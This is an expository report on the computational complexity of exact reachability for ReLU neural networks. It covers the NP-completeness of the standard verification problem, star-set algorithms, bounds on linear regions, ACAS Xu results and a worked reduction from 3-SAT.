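# Exact reachability for neural networks: its computational complexity and what it implies for verifying large models

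## The question a verifier answers, and how its difficulty is measured

The reachable set of a neural network is the set of all outputs it can produce from a given set of inputs. When a network helps to steer a car, read a medical scan or approve a loan, some outputs must never occur, and the network can produce one of them only if it is in the reachable set. Running the network on test cases reveals some members of the set. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, tries to prove whether any of the given inputs can lead to a forbidden output, covering all of them at once.

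Published results on how much computation such a proof requires range from "NP-complete" to "undecidable". They differ mostly because they address different versions of the problem, so the problem needs to be worded carefully.

### Networks, specifications and witnesses

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, defines a layer by a matrix A of weights, a list b of biases and an activation function f. Given an input x, the layer computes f(A·x + b), in which each entry belongs to one neuron. The next layer takes that result as its input. In a ReLU network, each layer's activation function is either ReLU(z) = max(0, z), applied separately to each neuron's weighted sum, or the identity, which leaves the sum unchanged and mostly appears in the last layer.

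ReLU makes the questions below hard to answer. Without it, the layers would reduce to a single affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant for each output), and linear programming would solve the questions quickly.

One of Bollig's example networks has three ReLU neurons and computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). The formula is easy to check because the last two terms always add up to x2. A second network has the same shape but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it is much less clear what it computes. It returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), so it seems to compute the maximum with a small error. But on (10, 0) it returns about 10.85. An error that large was hard to predict from the first three tests, and more tests alone would not show how large the error can get over a whole range of inputs.

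To pose the question precisely, one needs a network N, an input set X of allowed inputs and a target set T of outputs. In the standard setting both sets come as linear specifications, that is, as lists of linear inequalities. The reachable set is then

N(X) = { N(x) : x in X },

and the reachability problem is the yes-or-no question whether some x in X has N(x) in T. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, define it in this way. An input x that makes the answer yes is a witness.

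A safety property states that no allowed input leads to a forbidden output. If T is the set of forbidden outputs, the property is "for every x in X, N(x) lies outside T". It fails exactly when some x in X has N(x) in T. Such an x is a witness for the reachability problem, so the property holds exactly when the answer to that problem is no. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, likewise look for an input that satisfies a formula's negation instead of checking that the formula holds for every input.

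Many properties that people care about can be written as reachability problems, sometimes after a little reformulation. Robustness for an image classifier with ten classes becomes nine reachability problems, one per wrong class. The input set is a small box around one image, and the property fails if any wrong class can score at least as high as the right one. Fairness, in Bollig's version, means that two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender get the same decision. To check this, one treats two copies of the network as a single larger network and adds equations that force the other features to agree. Plain correctness can't be written this way. Bollig points out that it is extremely hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that someone who could do so would probably not need the network.

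### An example small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

- x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1]
- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

The question is whether y can exceed 2.5. Four inequalities define the input set (x1 ≥ −1, x1 ≤ 1, and the same for x2), and one inequality, y > 2.5, defines the target set.

The input (1, 1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, so y = 2. The input (1, 0) gives y = 1 + 1 = 2, (0, 1) gives y = 1, and (−1, 0) gives y = 0. None of these inputs is a witness, but four trials can't rule out a witness among the untested inputs. The reachable set is exactly the interval [0, 2], so no witness exists and the safety property "y never exceeds 2.5" holds.

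### Three tasks that people often confuse

For this network, computing the whole reachable set means returning the interval [0, 2], and deciding reachability means returning "no". Bounding the reachable set from outside means returning an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set and perhaps more. For instance, bounding h1 and h2 separately shows that each is at most 2, so y lies in [0, 4]. This bound is correct and rules out 4.5, but it is too loose to rule out 2.5.

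These tasks differ greatly in how much computation they require. An exact description of the reachable set can be so much longer than the description of the network that writing it down takes too long, even when a single witness would settle the yes-or-no question at once. An outside bound is easy to find if it doesn't have to be tight, since the set of all real numbers contains every possible output, but finding a tight one is difficult. Labels such as "NP-complete" and "PSPACE-hard" apply to yes-or-no questions, so the claim that "computing the reachable set is PSPACE-hard" has no definite meaning until the yes-or-no question is specified.

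A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never calls a property true when the property is false. It is complete if it always ends with a yes or a no, never with "unknown". Each condition is trivial to meet alone: a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete. Neither condition excludes false alarms, and for that reason a good exact verifier backs each "false" with a witness, which anybody can check by running the network once. Verifiers that rely on over-approximation are typically sound and incomplete; Henzinger and colleagues call their work "incomplete verification". (The "complete" in "NP-complete" is a different word for a different thing, explained below.)

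Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. The standard reachability problem assumes exact arithmetic, but real chips round. Henzinger and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who found adversarial inputs for the floating-point version of a network even though a verifier had proved the idealised version robust against such inputs. The proof was valid, but it applied to a slightly different function from the one the chip computed.

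### Measuring difficulty by the length of the written problem

Complexity theory measures the time or memory needed to solve a problem as a function of n, the number of symbols it takes to write the problem down. For reachability, these symbols encode every weight and bias, and the inequalities for X and T. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) count one symbol for the sign of a fraction p/q and one for each binary digit of p and q, so 3/8 takes seven symbols: the sign, 11 and 1000.

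An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed k, it never needs more than about n^k steps on a text of length n. With k = 2, a text twice as long takes four times as many steps. If an algorithm needs 2^n steps instead, each extra symbol doubles the number of steps. These are worst-case measures, so the bound has to hold even for the hardest network of each length.

Difficulty is measured relative to the length of the input, so it depends on how numbers are written. One million takes 20 digits in binary, where a number n takes about log₂ n digits, but a million symbols in unary, where n is written as a row of n marks. Everybody writes weights in binary or something equally compact. The choice matters for the bit-width of a quantised network, which is the fixed, usually small, number of bits the network uses to store and compute each number.

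An algorithm that writes out one stored number of bit-width b, bit by bit, needs b steps. If the problem states b in unary, b is no larger than the length of the input, so the algorithm is fast by the standard above. If the problem states b in binary, 20 binary digits are enough to require numbers a million bits long, and b steps are exponential in the length of the input. According to Alsmann and colleagues, binary suits the practical setting where a network comes with a specification of which bit-width to use, while unary suits a network already on a chip, where the registers physically have that many bits.

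### The complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no problems that can be solved or checked within a stated amount of time or memory. This report uses six. In the table, "exponential" means 2 raised to some polynomial in n.

| Class | What puts a problem in the class | Proved different from P? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | An algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time | – |
| NP | Every yes answer has a proof of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | No |
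| coNP | Every no answer has such a proof | No |
| PSPACE | An algorithm finds the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | No |
| NEXPTIME | Every yes answer has a proof of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time | Yes |
| EXPSPACE | An algorithm finds the answer with an exponential amount of memory | Yes |

For NP, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an everyday example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post: find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A list of 300 names proves that such a group exists, and a computer can check the list by looking up 44,850 pairs. Finding the list is another matter. According to Fortnow, nobody knows a significantly faster way than trying all the groups. (In the general problem the size of the group is part of the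 input, along with the network of friendships.)

If no such group exists, nobody knows a comparably short proof of that, which is why coNP is defined as a separate class. Verification has the same asymmetry, since one witness proves that a safety property fails, but a proof that it holds must account for every allowed input. If a reachability problem is in NP, deciding whether the matching safety property holds is in coNP.

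Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each case of A into a case of B with the same answer. For example, swapping friends and non-friends in the Facebook data turns the search for 300 mutual friends into a search for 300 mutual strangers. A fast algorithm for finding strangers would therefore give a fast algorithm for finding friends, so finding strangers is at least as hard. Showing that reachability is hard thus requires translating a problem already thought to be hard into a reachability problem for neural networks. The reverse translation would only show that reachability is no harder than that problem.

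A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Terms such as "PSPACE-hard" and "EXPSPACE-complete" follow the same pattern. Hardness gives a lower bound on a problem's difficulty, and membership in the class gives an upper bound. Because reductions compose, reducing one NP-complete problem to a new problem is enough to prove the new problem NP-hard. The usual starting point is 3-SAT, which Fortnow calls the prototypical NP-complete problem in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A 3-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of three variables or negated variables, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true.

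PSPACE may contain harder problems because an algorithm can reuse memory but not time. Its standard hardest problem is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Each true-or-false variable in such a formula is introduced by "for every" or "there is". For example, "for every x there is a y with y ≠ x" is true because y can be the opposite of x. Reversing the order gives "there is a y such that for every x, y ≠ x", which is false because a y chosen in advance equals one of the two values of x.

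Longer formulas can be read as a game between two players. One sets the "there is" variables and tries to make the formula true, while the other sets the "for every" variables and tries to make it false. The problem is to decide whether the first player can always win. A computer can play through every line of the game in turn and store only the current one, so it needs only polynomial memory even though the number of lines is exponential. Writing down a winning strategy can take much more space, because a move that depends on k earlier moves by the opponent may need a table with 2^k entries. No one knows of a short proof that would put the problem in NP.

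### Which differences between the classes are proved

Every problem in P is also in NP and in coNP. Both classes lie inside PSPACE, since an algorithm can try every possible short proof in turn, reusing the same memory for each. PSPACE lies inside NEXPTIME, which lies inside EXPSPACE.

Exponential memory provably solves problems that polynomial memory cannot. Both PSPACE and P therefore differ from EXPSPACE, so an EXPSPACE-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. A similar proof about time separates P from NEXPTIME.

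The first four classes in the table are believed to differ, but no one has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, so all four could be the same. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), by Ryan Williams, gives the best result on P versus PSPACE. It proves that some problems solvable with memory proportional to n need nearly n² steps. Earlier bounds for general models of computation had reached only about n log n. Separating P from PSPACE would require ruling out n³ steps, n⁴ steps and every other fixed power.

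Most theorists nevertheless expect the classes to differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. It had been 97% until October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithm is faster than that but still slower than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. Still, the result means that "NP-complete" should not be read as "needs exponential time". Aaronson's confidence fell to 95% after the refutation, then rose a point in November, when the same two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Fortnow argues in Computational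 Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP were proved, programs could still do well on the cases that arise in practice. A hardness result rules out a method that is fast on every case, but the cases on which a given method is slow may be rare or contrived.

The standard verification problem for neural networks, with exact arithmetic and linear specifications, is NP-complete, so it could be PSPACE-hard only if NP and PSPACE were the same class. Neural network verification is often said to be PSPACE-hard, which Henzinger and colleagues proved for one variant. In that variant, the network is quantised, the bit-width is given in binary, and the property is a bit-vector specification, which uses equality and bitwise AND, OR and NOT over the stored bits.

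## Computing the whole reachable set exactly

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a single affine function on each. One can therefore compute the reachable set by finding the regions that the input set touches and mapping the part of the input set in each region to its outputs. The amount of computation depends on how many regions the input set touches.

### Why the network is affine on each linear region

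A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias, before ReLU is applied. The neuron is on for a given network input if its pre-activation is positive, and off otherwise. An activation pattern lists which neurons are on, and the network inputs that share a pattern form a linear region.

Fixing the pattern removes the maximum from the formula. ReLU then just multiplies each pre-activation by a known 1 or 0, and a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros does this for a whole layer. On one region, a network with two hidden layers computes

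N(x) = A3·D2·(A2·D1·(A1·x + b1) + b2) + b3.

Multiplying this out leaves a single affine function of x.

The region has flat sides. A neuron in the first hidden layer is on when x satisfies a linear inequality. A neuron in the second is on when the first layer's outputs satisfy a linear inequality. Those outputs are affine in x as long as the first layer's pattern stays the same, so this condition is also a linear inequality in x. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, extend this argument to all layers by induction. They also warn that the literature contains six definitions of "linear region" that aren't all equivalent. One of their small networks has seven regions when counted by activation pattern but only three when counted by affine pieces of the function it computes. Patterns matter here because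 the algorithm below splits the input set by pattern.

A polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, such as a polygon in the plane. If the input set X is a polytope, so is the part of X inside any one region, once the region's boundary is included. Including the boundary adds no new outputs because ReLU is continuous. Affine maps turn polytopes into polytopes, so the reachable set is a union of polytopes, at most one per pattern, and s neurons allow at most 2^s patterns. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) formally proves this structure, which most verification work uses without stating it.

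### Splitting the input set layer by layer

Trying all 2^s patterns would be wasteful, since most of them usually belong to no input at all. Tran, Musau and colleagues, in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, instead push the input set through the network and split it only where they have to:

1. Start with a list that contains one piece, the input set X.
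2. Apply the next layer's affine map, A·x + b, to every piece on the list.
3. For each neuron in the layer, use linear programming to find the range of its pre-activation over the piece.
4. If the pre-activation is never negative, leave the piece alone. If it is never positive, set that coordinate to 0 throughout the piece. If it can have either sign, cut the piece in two where the pre-activation is 0, keep the non-negative part as it is, and set the coordinate to 0 throughout the negative part.
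5. Repeat from step 2 until no layers remain. An output layer without ReLU needs only the affine map.

Together, the pieces in the final list form exactly the reachable set. Handling a layer's neurons in a different order changes the intermediate pieces but not the result. Deciding a reachability problem then takes one more linear program per final piece, to check it against the target set T. Each piece can be processed independently, so the work is easy to divide among many processors.

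### Star sets

The algorithm repeatedly applies affine maps and makes cuts, so its speed depends on how it stores the pieces. If a piece is stored as a list of inequalities, a cut just adds one to the list. But setting a coordinate to 0 flattens the piece, and finding the inequalities of the flattened piece takes a lot of computation. If a piece is stored as a list of corners, affine maps are easy but cuts are hard, and the list can be very long. For example, a cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces but more than a million corners. The polyhedron version of the algorithm keeps converting between the two forms, and *NNV* (2020), which describes the same group's verification tool, names these conversions among the main reasons why it scales poorly.

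Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the conversions by storing each piece as a star set. A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v1, …, vm and a list of linear constraints C·α ≤ d on m coefficients. It stands for the set

{ c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm : C·α ≤ d }.

Applying the affine map W·x + b changes the centre to W·c + b and each basis vector v to W·v, but does not change the constraints. Cutting the set with the inequality h·x ≤ g keeps the centre and basis vectors and adds the constraint (h·V)·α ≤ g − h·c, where the columns of V are the basis vectors. Setting a coordinate to 0 is also an affine map. Every step of the algorithm therefore requires a matrix multiplication or adds one row to C, and only the range and emptiness checks need linear programming.

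Starting with c = 0 and the unit vectors as the basis is convenient because the coefficients α then represent the network's inputs at every layer. At the output layer, a star's constraints describe a part of the input set that lies in one linear region, and its centre and vectors describe the affine function on that region. If a star overlaps the forbidden outputs, adding the inequalities of T to its constraints gives every input in that part that causes a violation. Doing this for all the stars gives the complete set of witnesses, whereas most exact solvers stop after finding one.

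### The small network, worked by hand

The network from the previous section has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The input square is a star with centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints −1 ≤ α1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α2 ≤ 1.

The first affine map sends x to z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The basis vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the constraints stay the same. The corners of the square map to (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), so the pre-activations fill the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. Both z1 and z2 range over [−2, 2], so both neurons force a cut.

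Cutting at z1 = 0 adds the constraint α1 + α2 ≥ 0 to one half and α1 + α2 ≤ 0 to the other, where the algorithm then sets z1 to 0. In that second half the basis vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the half-diamond collapses onto a vertical line. Cutting both halves at z2 = 0 gives four stars, one per activation pattern:

| h1, h2 | Condition on the inputs | Piece of the hidden layer's set | Output y | Range of y |
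| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on, on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | triangle (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) | 2·x1 | [0, 2] |
| on, off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | segment from (0,0) to (2,0) | x1 + x2 | [0, 2] |
| off, on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | segment from (0,0) to (0,2) | x1 − x2 | [0, 2] |
| off, off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | point (0,0) | 0 | {0} |

The two segments are edges of the triangle and the point is one of its corners, so the hidden layer's reachable set is the triangle. The output is y = h1 + h2, which runs from 0 at the corner (0, 0) to 2 along the opposite edge. The output's reachable set is therefore exactly [0, 2].

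To check whether y can exceed 2.5, we add the constraint y > 2.5 to each star. For the star with both neurons on, this constraint becomes 2·α1 > 2.5, which contradicts α1 ≤ 1. It also contradicts the constraints of the other three stars, so y cannot exceed 2.5. The point (2, 2), which would give the looser bound of 4, lies outside the triangle.

### How many regions there can be

If every neuron cuts every piece, the number of pieces doubles s times and reaches 2^s. Geometry often gives a much smaller bound. Each neuron in the first hidden layer changes sign along a flat cut through the input space. If that space is a plane, n cuts divide it into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. Two cuts make four pieces, as in the example. Fifty cuts make at most 1,276, although 50 neurons have about 10^15 conceivable patterns.

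In d dimensions, n flat cuts make at most on the order of n^d pieces. Inside each of these pieces the next layer's neurons again make flat cuts, so each hidden layer multiplies the count by at most about n^d. A network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden layers if one counts the output layer, which gives a bound of order

n^((ℓ−1)d)

for d inputs and at most n neurons per hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, turn this argument into an algorithm that lists all the full-dimensional regions in about that many steps, times a polynomial in the length of the problem. For fixed d and ℓ the total is polynomial. (Whether the yes-or-no question requires visiting all the regions is a separate matter.)

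With two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the bound on the number of regions is of order 10^4 for one input, 10^8 for two, 10^20 for five and 10^40 for ten. A computer that processed a million regions per second would need under two minutes for 10^8 regions, but about three million years for 10^20. From 16 inputs on, the total number of patterns, 2^200 or about 10^60, is the smaller bound.

Real networks tend to have far fewer regions than these bounds allow. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Hanin and Rolnick that a random network with m neurons and p inputs has on the order of m^p/p! regions on average. For a network with five inputs and 300 neurons in six hidden layers of 50, that is roughly 2·10^10 regions, compared with a worst-case bound of about 10^51. A particular input set may intersect only a few of these regions.

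There is no known quick way to find the number of regions in advance. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. With two hidden layers, it is already NP-hard to decide whether there is more than one region. In practice, one often learns the number of regions by running the algorithm to completion.

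### Why the answer can be too long to write down

For some networks, listing the reachable set takes exponentially long however clever the algorithm is. The standard example uses the tent function

T(t) = 2·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as t goes from 1/2 to 1. Applying T twice gives two teeth, and each further application doubles their number. After L applications the graph is a zigzag of 2^L straight segments. According to *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), L hidden layers of three neurons each are enough to compute it, while a network with a single hidden layer would need at least 2^L − 1 neurons. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) explains the difference: adding two zigzag functions with k and l pieces gives at most k + l pieces, but feeding one into the other can give k·l.

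A network can output x as well as the zigzag's height by using two neurons per layer to compute the tent and a third to pass x along unchanged. For inputs in [0, 1], its reachable set is then the whole zigzag in the plane. Describing this set exactly takes at least 2^L polytopes, because a polytope is convex and can cover at most one of the zigzag's straight segments.

The network's description grows only in proportion to L. With L = 100, the network has 300 neurons, and its reachable set has about 1.3·10^30 segments. Printing them at a billion segments per second would take about 40 trillion years. A proof that P = NP would not help, because writing the answer alone takes that long. Yet a yes-or-no question about the same network can be easy. For example, the input x = 1/2^100 shows that the zigzag reaches height 1, because it doubles at every layer and arrives at exactly 1. This witness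 takes about a hundred binary digits to write.

The sawtooth is a contrived network. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* proves that the overall weight size needed to represent it, by the paper's measure, grows exponentially with L, so training that keeps weights small probably won't produce one. But the sawtooth still rules out any algorithm that lists the reachable set quickly for every network.

The argument applies only to explicit lists. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) describes the exact set with linear equations in continuous variables between −1 and 1 and binary variables equal to −1 or 1. A network with s neurons needs s binary variables, 4s continuous ones and 3s equations, apart from those that describe the input set, so the 300-neuron sawtooth needs only a few hundred binary variables. The description can be this short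 because the network and its input set already describe the reachable set briefly and exactly. However, checking whether a hybrid zonotope intersects a target set means solving a mixed-integer program, which may have to search through the combinations of the binary variables. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that for this reason the representation works only on small networks so far.

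### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test of exact methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers trained 45 networks to replace a lookup table that took up too much memory. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each. Its five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories. The network's advice is the advisory with the lowest score, so a typical safety property requires that "clear of conflict" never scores lowest in a given range of encounters.

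In 2019, Tran and colleagues tested the star method on 17 network-property pairs and found all of them safe. Each took between 6 seconds and 25 minutes on 90 processor cores. On average, the method was about 19 times as fast as Reluplex, an exact solver that answers the yes-or-no question without building the reachable set. It was also more than 70 times as fast as the polyhedron version on the same 90 cores.

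Much of the factor of 19 comes from parallel computing, which Reluplex did not use. In the one case where Tran and colleagues varied the number of cores, the star method took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten, while Reluplex took 653 seconds. The star method's main advantages were that its work divides well among cores and that one computed set can be used to check several properties. For one network the set consisted of 421 stars. When Tran and colleagues changed the property so that the network violated it, 60 of those stars reached the forbidden outputs, and building the complete set of witnesses from them took about a second.

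The same experiments included networks that recognize images of handwritten digits, each with 784 inputs. The exact method finished on one with 140 neurons but reached the one-hour limit on all four larger ones, which had between 250 and 4,000 neurons.

### What exact computation handles now

Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, wrote a new implementation of the star method and ran it on eight threads with a 48-hour limit. Two of the ACAS Xu properties took an average of 98 and 279 seconds per network. Two others averaged about 10 and 12 hours, and three of those runs hit the time limit. The networks were all the same size, so the difference comes from how many regions the input set meets. For one property, the number of stars ranged from 542 to 13,143 across the 13 networks in the paper's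 table. Removing the upper limit on one aircraft's speed raised the number of stars for one of those networks from 9,837 to 95,003.

They found the same pattern with 12-input networks that keep a drone hovering. The exact method finished 12 of 16 tasks. It took under a second for one property of a 448-neuron network, but failed to finish within 48 hours for another property of a 192-neuron network.

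Another approach lists the regions by moving from each one to its neighbours. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all choices of weights, a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. With eight inputs the average is at most 16, so each step is manageable even when there are too many steps to complete. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) points out that such a search can also stop at the first violation, whereas the layer-by-layer method has to compute the whole set first.

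The fastest program of this kind is Hyperlyve, which Yarbrough and colleagues built to prove that control systems are stable. Because the regions of one layer subdivide independently in the next, Hyperlyve can divide them among processor cores that work without coordinating. On a 64-core processor, it listed 6.3 million regions of a network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes, while the two rival programs did not finish within an hour. Applying each region's affine function to that region then gives the reachable set.

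Exact sets are thus practical to compute today for networks with around a dozen inputs or fewer and a few hundred neurons, if the input set meets no more than a few million regions. Networks with more inputs are possible if the input set is small enough to meet few regions. NNV, the tool that grew out of the star method, still offers exact computation. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), its team describes first running a fixed number of sample inputs to search for a violation, then choosing between the exact method and an over-approximation based on the size of the network and of the input.

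## Why the standard yes-or-no question is NP-complete

A full list of the reachable set can be exponentially long, but answering a yes-or-no question may not require it. One linear region that contains a witness is enough to prove a yes. The hard part is finding such a region or showing that none exists.

In the standard problem, N is a ReLU network with rational weights and biases, and linear inequalities with rational coefficients define the input set X and the target set T. The question is whether some real-valued x in X has N(x) in T when all arithmetic is exact. The proof of NP-completeness shows that this problem is in NP and then reduces 3-SAT to it.

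### A short proof for every yes

The short proof is an activation pattern, with one bit per ReLU neuron. For an ACAS Xu network it is 300 bits long. Bollig writes each ReLU as an either-or statement: either the pre-activation z is at most 0 and the output is 0, or z is positive and the output is z. An activation pattern picks one side of every such statement. Sälzer and Lange check a pattern in essentially this way:

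1. For each neuron that the pattern marks as on, replace ReLU by the identity, so that the output equals z, and add the constraint z ≥ 0.
2. For each neuron marked as off, replace the output by 0 and add the constraint z ≤ 0.
3. Add the inequalities for X and T.
4. Solve the resulting linear program, which has one variable for each input and each neuron.

The linear program is only slightly longer than the original problem, and linear programming takes polynomial time.

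Some pattern passes this check exactly when the answer is yes. If a witness x exists, running the network on x produces a pattern, and x together with the values of all the neurons solves the linear program for that pattern. Conversely, if the linear program for some pattern has a solution, the constraints force every neuron to have the value that ReLU would give it, so the input part of the solution is a witness. (If z = 0, both sides of the either-or give 0, and it doesn't matter which one the pattern picks.)

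We can ask whether y can reach 1.5 in the small network from before, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2 and the inputs are in [−1, 1]. The pattern "h1 on, h2 off" gives the constraints x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. The point (0.75, 0.75) satisfies them, so the answer is yes. The pattern "both off" gives y = 0, so its linear program has no solution. One pattern without a solution doesn't prove that the answer is no, because another pattern may work.

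Textbooks usually describe this as an algorithm that "guesses" the pattern and then checks it. "Guesses" is shorthand for the definition of NP, which requires that a short proof exists but not that anyone can find it quickly. Trying every pattern means solving up to 2^s linear programs for s ReLU neurons, or about a million for 20 neurons, however many inputs the network has. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is in P for any class of networks with at most a fixed number of ReLU neurons.

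A single mixed-integer program can also encode the pattern of active and inactive neurons. Each neuron gets a variable b that must be 0 or 1, and its pre-activation is written as a difference p − q of two non-negative numbers. The constraints p ≤ M·b and q ≤ M·(1 − b) force p or q to be 0, so p is the neuron's output. M must be at least as large as the absolute value of every possible pre-activation, and such a number is only guaranteed to exist if the input set is bounded. The argument that uses the pattern as a proof also works for unbounded input sets. It extends to specifications that join inequalities with "or", since the proof can record which alternative holds.

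### Why a witness alone needs an extra argument

A proof for NP must have polynomial length, so a witness x can serve as one only if it is short enough. It would be an even simpler proof, checked by running the network on x and seeing whether the output is in T. But x is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Even if some witness is a list of fractions, the shortest such witness might exceed polynomial length.

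Other kinds of network can involve numbers that are too long to write down in polynomial time. If neurons could square their inputs, a specification could require x² = 2, and the only witnesses would be irrational. Repeatedly squaring 2 gives 4, 16, 256 and so on, reaching about 2^n binary digits after n rounds.

With ReLU neurons, every yes answer has a witness of polynomial length, as Sälzer and Lange note in their 2022 paper. The short witness for the 100-layer sawtooth is an example. The bound on length follows from the linear program. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one that can be found by solving a system of linear equations taken from its constraints. Each coordinate of that solution is a ratio of two determinants, and the number of digits in a determinant is polynomial in the length of the system.

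### Turning a logic formula into a network

The hardness proof translates any 3-SAT formula into a network and a specification, so that the answer to the reachability problem is yes exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Each variable becomes one input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The rest of the network consists of small building blocks called gadgets.

- A literal is a variable or a negated variable. The variable is x itself, and its negation is 1 − x, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Neither needs a neuron of its own, since the next weighted sum can absorb it.
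- For a clause, let s be the sum of its three literals. The gadget, which comes from Alsmann and colleagues, is ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). For s = 0 it gives 0 − 0 = 0, for s = 1 it gives 1 − 0 = 1, for s = 2 it gives 2 − 1 = 1, and for s = 3 it gives 3 − 2 = 1. The output is thus 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is.
- For the conjunction of m clauses, add up the clause outputs. None of them exceeds 1, so the sum is m only if every clause output is 1.
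- To test that an input is 0 or 1, compute t = 1/2 − ReLU(1/2 − x) − ReLU(x − 1/2). For x = 0 this is 1/2 − 1/2 − 0 = 0, and for x = 1 it is 1/2 − 0 − 1/2 = 0. For x = 1/4 it is 1/2 − 1/4 − 0 = 1/4, and for x = 1/2 it is 1/2. Between 0 and 1 the result is always positive.

The test is necessary because linear inequalities can't restrict an input to the two values 0 and 1. Any set they define is convex, so if it contains 0 and 1 it also contains everything in between.

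Consider the formula (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3). Its network computes

- s1 = x1 + x2 + x3
- s2 = (1 − x1) + (1 − x2) + x3
- c1 = ReLU(s1) − ReLU(s1 − 1)
- c2 = ReLU(s2) − ReLU(s2 − 1)
- y = c1 + c2

and the test values t1, t2 and t3 for the three inputs. It has ten ReLU neurons in one hidden layer, and its outputs are y, t1, t2 and t3. The input set requires every input to lie in [0, 1], and the target set requires y = 2 and t1 = t2 = t3 = 0.

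| Input (x1, x2, x3) | s1 | c1 | s2 | c2 | y | t1, t2, t3 | In the target set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 3/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | no |

The assignment (1, 0, 0) makes the formula true, so it is a witness. The assignment (1, 1, 0) makes the second clause false, so y is below its target. The fractional input reaches y = 2 although it isn't an assignment, and only the tests keep it out of the target set. Without the tests, the reduction would fail because setting every input to 1/2 makes every literal 1/2 and every clause sum 3/2, so y would reach its target for every formula, even those that no assignment makes true.

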